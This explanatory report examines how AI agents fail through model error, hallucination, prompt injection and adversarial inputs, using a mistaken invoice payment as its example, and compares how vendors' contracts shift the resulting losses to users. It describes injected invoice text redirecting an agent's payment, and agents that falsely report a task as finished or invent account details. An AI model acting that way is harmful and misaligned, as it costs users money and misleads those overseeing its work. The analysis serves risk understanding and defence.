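# Hallucination, prompt injection and adversarial inputs in AI agents: what vendors disclaim and what can be prevented

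## AI agents, four kinds of failure and what a disclaimer is

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. Agents write and run code, search the web, answer customers and pay bills. The companies that sell them warn that agents may make mistakes, invent facts, follow instructions hidden in a document, or misread material made to mislead them. Their contracts usually make the user bear any resulting loss. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on how far anyone can prevent these failures, and some are easier to prevent than others.

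The term "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes an agent in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that an agent does this with little or no human oversight. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from "workflows", in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand. In an agent, the model chooses each step as it goes, which makes the agent useful for open-ended work but also means that nobody can check the steps in advance.

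### How the loop works

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, works. The software around the model, often called the harness, first assembles a prompt, which is one long text containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. From this text, the model produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to act outside itself, for instance by opening a file or running a command. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again on the whole text. This repeats until the model produces a message and no tool call. One request can lead to hundreds of calls, and because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version when it grows too long.

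The model works from a single text. When the agent opens a supplier's invoice, the invoice is added to that text alongside the user's instructions. A mistake at the third step is still there at the thirtieth unless a later result exposes it. Anthropic describes tool results as the "ground truth" by which an agent can assess its progress, but also warns of compounding errors. Some tool results are a poor check. For example, a payment confirmation shows that the money was sent, but not whether it went to the right place.

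A chatbot's false statement usually does harm only when a person relies on it. Bengio and colleagues include among their examples of hallucination a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that did not exist, which would harm a passenger who counted on it. An agent can do harm without anyone relying on what it says because, as Bolin puts it, its output "is not limited to the assistant message", and its tool calls change things directly. Somebody may check an account number in a chatbot's reply before using it, but an agent that puts the same number in a call to a payment tool makes a payment. According to Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI*, a guide for the university's staff and students, once a model has tools, "bad text" can turn into deleted files, messages to the wrong audience or a restricted folder opened to everyone.

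A firm can bring a person back into the process by requiring approval before each payment. This uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save, and the Frontier Model Forum is concerned that users might click through the requests without reading them, creating only an illusion of oversight.

### Four labels and one invoice

A *model error* is a mistake by the model that no attacker caused, such as misreading an instruction or choosing a bad action. A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. It could count as a kind of model error, but it has its own causes and remedies, such as training a model to admit when it does not know something. *Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction to follow. An *adversarial input* is an input designed to make a model misread or misclassify it.

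The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), compiled for the US standards agency NIST, defines these terms more broadly. An "adversarial example" is any modified input that induces "misclassification or misbehavior", which can include injected text. "Prompt injection" also covers a user's own attempts to override the rules set by a system's builder. The narrower senses used here suit a discussion of who should bear a loss, because in them the attacker is a third party and the user is usually the victim.

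Suppose a small firm uses an agent to pay its bills. An invoice for $8,000 arrives from a supplier, Marlow Print. The agent opens the invoice, looks up the supplier in the firm's ledger and makes the payment, but the money goes to the wrong account. If the agent's log resembles the records Bolin describes for Codex, whoever opens it afterwards will find every tool call with its exact arguments, every result, a short summary of the model's reasoning, and the reasoning itself in encrypted form.

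| What went wrong | Label | What the log would show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent confuses Marlow Print with Marlow Paint, another supplier | Model error | The ledger lookup returned both suppliers; the payment call carries Marlow Paint's account number |
| The invoice lacks an account number and the agent makes one up | Hallucination | The payment call carries a number that appears in no earlier document or tool result |
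| The invoice contains text addressed to the agent, naming a different account, and the agent obeys it | Prompt injection | The text is there in the opened invoice; the payment call carries the account it names |
| Someone has altered the invoice image so that the model misreads the account number | Adversarial input | A person looking at the stored image reads one number; the payment call carries another |

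The invented account number resembles a real case. Anthropic had an agent called Claudius run a small shop, and for a time Claudius told customers to send their payments to an account "that it hallucinated".

Real logs don't fit the table neatly. Suppose the number in the payment call matches nothing in the ledger but differs from Marlow Paint's by two digits. The model may have miscopied a real number from the wrong supplier, or it may have invented one that resembles a real number because it had just read one. The reasoning summary might help, but a model produced that too, and it may not describe what led to the digits. If the harness has since condensed the history and the log keeps only the condensed version, the original lookup is lost, and nobody can establish whether the number had a source.

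These definitions overlap. An agent that has paid the wrong Marlow will probably report that it has paid the right one, which is a false statement presented as fact. Stanford classifies misreading a spreadsheet and then updating records wrongly as acting on hallucinations, but by the definitions above it is a model error. A similar overlap appears in a test of month-end bookkeeping. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes how a model may correctly spot a discrepancy early on and then omit or contradict it in the final journal entry. Mercor sorted each model's failures by primary cause. Reasoning was by far the most common for the three best models, accounting for 79.2% of failures for Claude Fable 5, 75.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59.1% for Muse Spark 1.1. That suggests most bookkeeping failures are closer to the mix-up than to the invented number, though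 a count by primary cause has to put every mixed case in a single category.

Injected text and altered images are hard to tell apart for a different reason. Both arrive in a document from outside, and in both cases the log shows the document and then a bad payment. If the invoice is a scan with markings that a person would overlook, the model may have taken them as an instruction to pay another account, or it may have misread them as the supplier's own details. The image and the payment are the same either way. The log also doesn't show whether anyone altered the image on purpose. A coffee stain across the account number could cause the same misreading as a deliberate alteration, and it might take the supplier's original to tell which it was.

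Some wrong payments fall outside all four labels. If a fraudster sends a forged invoice with their own account number printed in plain type, and the agent reads it correctly and pays, that is ordinary invoice fraud, and it might have fooled a human clerk too. An agent could also pay the wrong account because the ledger is out of date. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, sort failures of agent systems into agent failure, external manipulation, and tool or resource malfunction. Outdated bank details would belong in the third category, since the agent correctly used the information it had. They consider a record of what an agent did, and why, essential for establishing accountability. Such records are harder to interpret when several agents pass work to one another, and Bengio and colleagues note that it may be hard to identify when and how a failure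 occurred in that setting.

### Average rates and worst cases

Model errors and hallucinations can happen without an attacker, while prompt injection and adversarial inputs require one. Researchers mostly study the two groups separately. Vassilev and colleagues exclude simple inaccuracy from their scope, and the Frontier Model Forum, even in a security brief, calls for separate tests of agents' reliability without adversarial inputs. There is a good statistical reason for this separation.

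Some failures happen without an attacker. If the agent sends one ordinary payment in 1,000 to the wrong account, a firm that pays 5,000 invoices a year can expect about five such errors. The firm can compare that with a human clerk's record, set money aside or look for insurance. If *f(x)* is the probability that the agent mishandles a particular invoice *x*, the average-case failure rate is the mean of *f(x)* over the invoices that the firm ordinarily receives. This rate is useful as long as the mix of invoices stays much the same. It hides some clustering, because an agent that confuses Marlow Print with Marlow Paint may do so again when both send bills next month. Bengio and colleagues also point out that agents built on the same underlying model may fail in correlated ways, so an insurer covering a thousand firms with the same agent should not assume that their failures will be independent.

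An attacker looks for the invoice with the highest *f(x)* among all those they can produce, and this maximum is the worst-case failure rate. It can be far higher than the average failure rate. If one conceivable invoice in a million defeats the agent every time, it barely raises the average, but the worst case is 100%.

Repeated attempts widen the gap. Suppose tests put the attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, at 1%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. Near-copies of a failed attack will tend to fail too, which lowers the odds. But attackers learn from the failures they can see, can send a version that works to every other firm with the same agent, and choose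 the amount on the invoice.

A low attack success rate therefore offers less assurance than an equally low error rate. Vassilev and colleagues caution that current evaluations may underestimate the weaknesses open to attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck" than the testers had. They also caution that a result holds only until someone devises the next attack.

For the worst to happen, somebody has to want the firm's money and get a document in front of its agent. The damage then depends on what the agent has permission to do. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts an injection that does little harm inside a tightly confined agent with the same injection in an agent that has broad access to files and stored passwords. In the invoice example, a payment tool that could pay only accounts already in the ledger would block the invented number. It would also block the attacker's account, whether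 the model obeyed the invoice or misread it, unless that account was already in the ledger. It would not stop the mix-up between the two Marlows.

### The contract terms

If the bank cannot recover the $8,000, the firm will look at its contract with the agent's vendor. A vendor that sells a product "as is" sells it with whatever faults it has, and the buyer accepts them. A warranty is a promise about quality, and a *warranty disclaimer* is a clause in which the vendor declines to make such a promise, for example that the agent is accurate or fit for paying bills. The clause often tries to exclude unwritten promises that the law would otherwise read into the sale.

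A *liability cap* limits how much the vendor must pay, whatever the loss. If the cap is one year's fees and the firm pays $600 a year, the firm can recover at most $600 of its $8,000, even if it proves that the vendor was at fault. An *indemnity* deals with claims by outsiders, and either the vendor or the firm can give one. If the agent had also emailed a customer's private records to a stranger, the customer might sue either of them. An indemnity given by the firm would oblige it to cover the vendor's costs if the customer sued the vendor. If the customer sued the firm instead, the firm would need an indemnity from the vendor to have its own costs covered.

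An on-screen notice that the agent can make mistakes informs the user but is not one of these four terms, although a vendor may later argue that a user who had read it knowingly took the risk. Unless the contract makes an exception, the four terms apply regardless of why the payment went wrong. A $600 cap, for example, stays at $600 whether the agent confused a supplier's name or paid an invoice that an attacker wrote.

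## What vendors' contracts and warnings say

Vendors' contracts usually make the user responsible for whatever an agent does. The wording is broad enough to cover all four failures in the Marlow Print example, though few contracts name any of them. Product warnings and help pages tend to be more specific. Anthropic, for instance, explains prompt injection at length on its help pages but does not mention it in the parts of its consumer contract on liability and agents' actions.

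A contract binds the user who accepts it and helps determine who owes what after a loss. A help page mostly gives advice, but it may have some legal effect because some contracts require users to follow the vendor's guidance. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) require users to comply with its terms, including any guidelines it posts "on the Services". Anthropic also strongly advises against letting its browser agent manage financial accounts, but it is unclear whether that advice counts as such a guideline. Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, which cover an agent for business use, more clearly require customers to follow the agent's documentation, including its recommended practices, but the documentation creates no warranty.

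### Terms for consumers

OpenAI's *Service terms* (updated 13 November 2026) supplement its main agreements with consumers and businesses and override them where the two conflict. Section 14 covers "dots and agentic features", which take actions and share content on a user's behalf. The user decides what access, authority and instructions to give them and is responsible for what they do. The user must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and messages.

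That standard is vague. A firm might review every payment above $10,000 and then lose money on an $8,000 invoice, and it could be hard to say whether the threshold was appropriate. Under section 14, that may not matter much to the firm, because it is responsible for the agent's actions however well it supervised them.

A separate part of the section, on purchases and payments, makes users responsible for transactions made on their behalf. They must give the agent "appropriate purchase guidance", monitor their accounts and promptly raise any errors with the bank or payment provider. The firm that lost $8,000 would therefore take its complaint to its bank. OpenAI does not distinguish here between an error by the model and a payment caused by an attacker, and it does not mention hallucination or prompt injection.

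Section 2 of the same document covers beta services, which include alpha, preview and early-access features. OpenAI offers these "as-is", disclaims all warranties for them, including any warranty that the user's content will be secure, and excludes them from every indemnity it gives. Section 7 covers apps that connect ChatGPT to outside services, such as a restaurant's booking site. Users are solely responsible for what they do through these apps and use them at their own risk. OpenAI tells them, in capital letters, not to enable an app unless they know and trust the service behind it. Injected text could reach the model through an untrusted service, so this is probably the closest the document comes to a warning about prompt injection.

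Anthropic's consumer terms, in force in the US since 8 October 2025, define "Actions" as things the service does on the user's behalf, "such as software manipulation, data processing, and system interactions". The user is responsible for all Actions and acknowledges that they "may not be error free or operate as you intended". The user also acknowledges that nobody should rely on an output or an Action without independently confirming its accuracy.

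Users can follow that advice for an output, but with an Action they may have nothing to confirm until the money has been sent. They could approve each payment beforehand, though the Frontier Model Forum fears that such approval requests could become a formality.

Anthropic provides the service "as is" and disclaims warranties of accuracy, reliability and security, among others. It caps its total liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous six months. A user who pays $50 a month could recover at most $300, and one who pays $10 a month at most $100. Anthropic says it would not offer the services on these terms without such limits. The user also agrees to indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from the user's use of the services or of Actions.

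Consumers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland get different terms. An archived, undated version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* for those countries describes Actions in the same words and makes the user responsible for them, but it preserves the consumer's legal right to a service of satisfactory quality and fit for purpose. It excludes liability only for unforeseeable losses, with exceptions for matters such as fraud. Since the wording on errors is the same, the extra protection presumably reflects European consumer law rather than a belief that Claude, Anthropic's model, makes fewer mistakes there. It would not help the firm in the invoice example, because the European terms forbid commercial use and exclude business losses.

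Google's general terms of May 2024 also cover its Gemini assistant. According to Loyal Agents, a project that wants agent providers to accept duties of loyalty to their users, these terms provide the service "as is" and cap Google's liability at $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. Google's notice that Gemini may be inaccurate appears on a separate privacy page.

The company behind the Grok chatbot changed its consumer terms in 2026 to cover agents. In April, when the company still traded as xAI, its *Terms of Service* made users responsible for "User Content", meaning what they typed in and what Grok produced. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, extend that clause to "Agentic Actions", which include browsing, running code, sending messages and dealing with third parties such as financial institutions. Users now bear any resulting "consequences, costs, or liabilities",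 and the company disclaims all liability for Agentic Actions as far as the law permits.

SpaceXSI is also one of the few vendors to name a failure in a contract, warning that both outputs and Agentic Actions may contain "hallucinations". That fits the invented account number in the invoice example. The terms do not mention prompt injection, but they exclude losses from "hacking, tampering, or other unauthorized access" unless the company's gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused them. It is debatable whether text hidden in an invoice would count, since the attacker never enters SpaceXSI's systems or the user's account. The user would probably bear the loss anyway, as the cost of an Agentic Action. SpaceXSI caps its liability at the amount the user has paid or $100, whichever is greater, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

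People who use Grok through the social network X are covered by X's terms instead. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), a notice of changes that took effect on 9 October, tells users that they are responsible for their use of the service, including "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf", but does not name any particular kind of failure.

### Warnings and help pages

Anthropic's help pages describe the dangers much more plainly than its contract does. *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, which covers an agent that works in the user's web browser, calls prompt injection the biggest risk facing such tools. It describes the company's safeguards and reports an attack success rate of under 0.08% in internal tests, but cautions that "the risk is not zero".

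The page lists uses that Anthropic strongly advises against, including managing financial accounts or investments, handling legal documents, processing medical information, and opening work accounts that hold sensitive company data. Paying a firm's bills through a browser would involve at least the first. The agent can still do some of these things, because Anthropic has it ask permission before opening a financial site instead of blocking such sites altogether.

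Under the heading "Your responsibility", Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for all of Claude's browser actions on their behalf, including:

- content it publishes and messages it sends
- purchases and financial transactions
- data it accesses or changes
- compliance with other websites' terms of service, including any limits on automated access

Anthropic's Cowork is an agent that can work across a user's files, browser and applications. *Use Claude Cowork safely* has a longer list of user responsibilities, adding scheduled tasks and anything Claude does by operating the user's desktop directly. Scheduled tasks run even when the user's computer is off. Anthropic acknowledges that users cannot monitor them in real time, and recommends starting with low-risk tasks and reviewing the results after each run.

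Some of the advice is hard to reconcile with the contract. The consumer terms tell users to confirm the accuracy of every Action they rely on, but Anthropic says on the Cowork page that users "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should watch for unexpected patterns. The second instruction is more realistic for an agent that may carry out hundreds of steps, but users who follow it would miss many errors. For example, an agent that opens the right invoice, looks in the right ledger and pays Marlow Paint would look normal even if it used the wrong account number. Anthropic does recommend approving actions manually when a mistake would be hard to undo, and gives purchases as an example.

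*Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a Microsoft page first published in October and last updated in December, describes a preview feature of Windows that gives agents their own accounts and a separate workspace on the user's computer. Microsoft warns that AI models "occasionally may hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs". It also warns that "cross-prompt injection", its term for prompt injection through documents or on-screen content, can lead to data theft and the installation of malware.

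The setting was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on. Microsoft recommended reading about the security implications first. Once enabled, the setting applied to everyone who used the device, so some people could be exposed to the risk without having seen the warning. Agents could then request access to six common folders, including Documents and Downloads. The page does not cover who pays if something goes wrong.

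### Business software

Some standard terms for business software are at least as strict as those for consumers, although businesses often have more power to negotiate. Docker sells tools for packaging and running software, and its products now include AI agents and confined environments for running them. Docker's (2026) subscription agreement, last updated on 26 August, has a clause headed "Output and Agentic Action Disclaimers", in which the customer acknowledges that each agent action takes place at the customer's direction and under the customer's control. The customer is responsible for the action and its results "as if Customer had performed them directly", whether or not anyone could have foreseen the action.

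The clause does not describe prompt injection accurately. An agent that obeys an attacker's text is acting against the customer's wishes, and the customer may not know it is happening. The clause makes sense only as an agreement about who is responsible for the action. It also treats mistakes by Docker's own agent the same as deliberate commands from the customer.

Docker excludes all liability for autonomous actions, "notwithstanding anything to the contrary" in the agreement, except where the law forbids the exclusion. Its separate liability cap of 12 months' fees for the relevant service would therefore rarely apply to an agent's mistake. The customer must also defend and indemnify Docker against outsiders' claims over anything an agent does on the customer's behalf. This includes actions inside Docker's own confined environments, where the customer is responsible for choosing which files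 and network addresses the agent can reach.

Cursor, a maker of coding tools and an affiliate of SpaceXSI, has similar terms for Grok Bot, which can browse websites, send messages, run code and make phone calls. Customers are solely responsible for its actions "whether or not such actions were intended, anticipated, or authorized", and they must arrange appropriate human review of financial transactions and other consequential steps. Cursor describes its own approval and automated-review controls as "aids only" and is not liable for any action that they fail to stop, so customers bear the loss even if they use every safeguard.

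The terms from Splunk (2026) divide losses somewhat more evenly between vendor and customer. Splunk, a Cisco company, sells software for monitoring computer systems. It states in its June 2026 terms that its AI products "may hallucinate", and that agentic features may produce "erroneous, unintended, or unwanted actions". Customers are responsible for configuring and monitoring these features and reviewing what they do. But Splunk promises commercially reasonable efforts to make them work as its documentation describes. It also accepts liability for losses that arise directly from a material defect in the features, from its gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or from a breach of its express obligations.

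How much that is worth depends on what counts as a material defect. Suppose an agent changes the settings of the wrong server. The customer would have a good case if a bug in Splunk's code gave the agent the wrong server name, but a weaker one if the code worked and the model made the mistake, at least where another company supplied the model. Splunk states that problems with the accuracy of third-party AI models are not material defects, but it does so in the clause on the customer's indemnity. A customer could argue that the statement therefore does not limit Splunk's own liability, though Splunk would surely argue that the term means the same thing in both places. If Splunk's reading prevailed, the customer would bear the losses from many model errors, including hallucinations. It is less clear whether prompt injection would involve a material defect, because Splunk does not define the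 term and a customer might call a missing safeguard a defect.

PromptArmor, which sells businesses alerts about changes to vendors' terms, gives further examples in *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*. It reports that ElevenLabs disclaims liability for output from outside model providers, and that LexisNexis disclaims liability for harm from relying on web content that its AI retrieves. PromptArmor selected these examples and has a commercial interest in the subject, so they don't show how common such clauses are. Wording also changes quickly. PromptArmor's quotations from Docker's agreement differ from the August 2026 text, although the substance is much the same.

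### Other companies' agents as visitors

Some companies have also begun to set conditions for outside agents that deal with them. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* require agents that visit the bank's systems to label their traffic "clearly and deterministically" and to answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. The bank may block them at its discretion. The terms hold whoever deploys an agent responsible for errors caused by its "incorrect interpretation or implementation of your instructions", and for anything it does beyond its authority.

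Under the rule about truthful answers, an agent's hallucinated claim to be human breaches the terms even if its user told it to be honest. PromptArmor argues that no language model can comply every time, because its answers vary.

Under these terms, the firm in the invoice example could find that neither OpenAI nor its bank accepts responsibility for the payment. OpenAI makes its users responsible for an agent's transactions and tells them to raise errors with the bank. If the agent had paid through Chase's website, JPMorgan Chase could reply that its terms make the user responsible for the agent's errors. However, those terms cover use of the website, and the firm might have stronger rights under its account agreement or banking law.

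### Which failures the documents name

The table lists contracts first and warnings last, and otherwise follows the order of the discussion above. "General" means the document mentions errors, inaccuracy or unintended actions without naming hallucination, prompt injection or adversarial input.

| Document | Date | Failures named | Who bears the loss | Cap on vendor's liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
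| OpenAI, service terms | 13 November 2026 | General | User | None in this document |
| Anthropic, US consumer terms | 8 October 2025 | General | User | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, European consumer terms | Undated | General | User, subject to statutory rights | No fixed sum; most unforeseeable losses excluded |
| Google, general terms, as summarized by Loyal Agents | 22 May 2024 | None in the summary | User | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |
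| SpaceXSI, consumer terms | 27 October 2026 | Hallucination | User | Fees paid or $100, whichever is greater, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| X, notice of new terms | In force 9 October 2026 | None | User | None in this document |
| Docker, subscription agreement | 26 August 2026 | General | Customer | 12 months' fees, but no liability for agents' actions |
| Cursor, Grok Bot terms | Undated | General | Customer, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | None in this document |
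| Splunk, specific terms | June 2026 | Hallucination | Customer, except for material defects, gross negligence, wilful misconduct or breach | None in this document |
| JPMorgan Chase, clause on visiting agents | Undated | General | Whoever deploys the agent | None in this clause |
| Anthropic, Claude in Chrome help page | Undated | Prompt injection | User | Not a contract |
| Anthropic, Cowork help page | Undated | Prompt injection | User | Not a contract |
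| Microsoft, Windows warning page | October 2025, updated December 2025 | Hallucination and prompt injection | Not stated | Not a contract |

Only the three warning pages mention prompt injection. Vendors may prefer general wording in their contracts because a clause about all of an agent's actions covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, while a list could lead to disputes about what it leaves out. But someone who reads only the contract learns that the agent may make mistakes, not that a stranger may be able to give it orders. A careful user would guard against these two risks in different ways.

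None of the documents explicitly mentions adversarial inputs in the narrow sense, such as an invoice image altered so that the model misreads a number. On its Cowork page, Anthropic defines prompt injection in terms of content "deliberately crafted by an external attacker to manipulate Claude's behavior". That definition might cover an altered image, although every example on the page involves instructions.

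### What vendors do accept

Vendors do cover some losses, most clearly from intellectual property claims. OpenAI indemnifies customers of its API and Enterprise service if a third party claims that the output infringes its intellectual property. The indemnity has six exceptions, including cases where the customer should have known that the output was likely to infringe, modified it, or disabled or ignored OpenAI's safety features. Docker's promise is narrower. It will defend customers against claims that its services infringe a US patent or copyright, but not against claims that arise from an AI agent's output or actions.

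Neither promise would help with the $8,000, which is the firm's own loss. OpenAI may cover one and not the other because of how much it controls in each case. It chose the training data and built the filters, and it can make the indemnity conditional on customers leaving those filters on. It has less influence over which invoices a customer's agent opens or how much money the agent can spend. But this explains the difference only partly, because OpenAI also built the model that misread the supplier's name.

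The other concessions mostly concern serious misconduct. Cursor accepts responsibility for losses to the extent that its gross negligence or wilful misconduct directly caused them, and SpaceXSI lifts its liability cap in such cases. Gross negligence generally means a severe lack of care, well beyond an ordinary mistake. A vendor that knew its agent was sending money to the wrong accounts and did nothing might meet that description, but one whose agent confuses two similar names once in a thousand payments probably would not. Of the business contracts here, only Splunk's makes the vendor liable for a defective agent without requiring the customer to prove something close to recklessness.

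### Studies of the terms

Three comparisons published in 2026 suggest that this pattern extends well beyond a few companies. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, including OpenAI, GitHub, Anthropic, JetBrains and Replit. Two researchers independently read the documents and sorted the clauses under four headings: ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and automated or delegated work. They discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed.

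Every provider ties rights over the output to responsibility for its correctness and legality. Typically, the user gets whatever rights the provider has in the code and is responsible for any harm it causes. Providers differ more on indemnities and liability caps. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains, for example, all require users to indemnify them against certain claims. Treude argues that the documents treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent did on its own. That is reasonable for a tool that suggests a line of code for a programmer to accept or reject, but Treude doubts that it suits an agent that plans and makes a long series of changes. The evidence is uneven, since the only document for Amazon's CodeWhisperer was a service-level agreement from 2023.

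In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms of six consumer services from the viewpoint of a user in the EU: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek. They used 59 questions to analyse 21 documents, in the versions available in November 2025. Two of the four annotators read each service's terms separately, and a colleague with experience of legal texts resolved their disagreements.

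All six providers made users liable for outputs, and none accepted liability itself or gave any assurance of quality. All but Google said they offered the service "as is". Loyal Agents found "as is" language in Google's general terms, so Google may have different wording for Europe, as Anthropic does. Pandit and colleagues object that users cannot fully control the outputs they are liable for, because an output depends on the model and the provider's hidden instructions as well as on what the user typed. They consider the terms potentially unfair under EU consumer law, though a court might not agree.

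The study also found that none of the terms gave users guidance on how to meet these responsibilities. However, it deliberately left out linked pages that providers described as informational or as guidance, so it would not have counted the good deal of practical advice in Anthropic's help pages. The finding still shows that users who read only the terms won't come across that advice.

The two annotators' records differed in 86 cases. In 57 of these only one had recorded an answer, and in the other 29 they had recorded different answers. Copilot accounted for 24 of the discrepancies and Le Chat for two. Le Chat's provider, Mistral, was the only one to put all its terms in a single document, while Microsoft's terms for Copilot also covered unrelated products. Six services are too few to prove that the layout caused the difference. If trained readers disagree this often about what a contract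 contains, though, ordinary users are unlikely to do better.

Loyal Agents compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as they stood on 19 April 2026 to find out whether the companies accept any of the legal duties of an agent for their AI products. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf and usually owes that person duties such as loyalty and care. The project sorted terms into those that expressly deny an agency relationship, those that shift risk to the user without mentioning one, those that do neither, and those that voluntarily accept defined duties. The terms for all four products fell into the second group, shifting risk without mentioning agency, and paying for a subscription made no material difference. OpenAI's and xAI's business contracts expressly denied any agency relationship.

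The three comparisons overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate samples would be. All of them include OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, and Anthropic's US consumer terms have not changed since October 2025. Some of the other terms have changed since they were compared. Loyal Agents classified Grok's terms six months before SpaceXSI added its disclaimer for Agentic Actions, and Treude used a January 2026 version of the OpenAI service terms that the company has since revised.

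## Model error: mistakes no attacker caused

In the invoice example, the most ordinary wrong payment came from mixing up Marlow Print and Marlow Paint. The agent had the right information but acted on it incorrectly. Nobody attacked it, and it didn't make anything up.

Agents take wrong steps in several ways. They may misunderstand the goal, for example by paying every bill that arrived this month when the firm asked them to pay the bills due this month. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions on difficult software tasks and that it chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended research task. An agent may also understand the goal but use the wrong tool or act on the wrong target, such as another supplier's account. In a long task, it may lose track of earlier steps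 and pay the same bill twice, or spot a discrepancy but leave it out of the final entry, as models did in Mercor's bookkeeping test. It may also stop too soon, paying 30 of 40 bills and reporting that it has finished.

### Errors and ordinary bugs

A conventional payment program could also confuse the two Marlows, for example if it compared only the first eight characters of each name. But it would make the same mistake every time, so a programmer could reproduce the fault, find and correct the line of code responsible, and add a test to catch it if it came back.

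An agent may pick the right supplier from an invoice on Monday and the wrong one from the same invoice on Tuesday. A vendor can make this mistake rarer by retraining the model or rewriting its standing instructions, but usually can't show that the mistake is gone, and the change may affect how the agent handles other invoices. For this reason, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated tests, with extra runs where results vary or mistakes would cost more. It also advises setting the minimum acceptable results before the tests begin.

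Some of the variation comes from deliberate randomness in how a model chooses its words, which developers can often switch off. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) switched it off for the models that allowed it, and attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and server load. Variation doesn't completely separate model errors from ordinary bugs, because some bugs appear only when two events happen to coincide, and some model errors recur on every run.

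### The arithmetic of long tasks

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step therefore has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
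| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The figures repeat along the diagonals because *pⁿ* is close to *e* raised to the power −*n*(1 − *p*), where *n*(1 − *p*) is the expected number of errors. An agent that makes one error on average has about a 37% chance of making none, however long the task. To have the same chance on a task ten times as long, it needs one-tenth the error rate.

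This calculation treats every error as fatal, which is too pessimistic because real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes. If an agent is 99% reliable at each step but repairs nine in ten of its errors before they do harm, its effective reliability is 99.9% per step, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But an agent can repair only the errors it detects. A failed test may alert a coding agent that it has broken a program, but a payment confirmation doesn't show that the payment was a mistake.

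Errors also cluster, because one mistake can lead to others and some tasks are more error-prone than the rest. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks of 100 steps each and gets 20 steps wrong, an error rate of 1%. If the errors can't be repaired, all 20 tasks fail when each contains one error, but only one fails when a single task contains them all.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example of this clustering. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

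### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures to distinguish occasional from dependable success. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines pass@*k* as the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* as the probability that all *k* succeed. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt has a pass@5 above 99.99% but a pass^5 of 59%.

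Which measure matters depends on the work. A mathematician with software that checks proofs needs only one correct proof and can discard the failed attempts. A firm paying a bill needs the first attempt to be right, because it pays each bill only once.

The two measures also distinguish agents with the same average. One agent might fail at random on 10% of attempts, while another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%. The second agent's pass@5 and pass^5 are both 90%. It would probably suit the firm better, because a clerk can handle the bills it fails on once the firm has learned which ones they are.

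Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, running each task five times. GAIA has 165 research and file-handling tasks. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline's customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the other 26.

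The consistency score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the five runs that succeed, and these scores are averaged over all tasks. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for every model, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Over the two years, models became substantially more accurate, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

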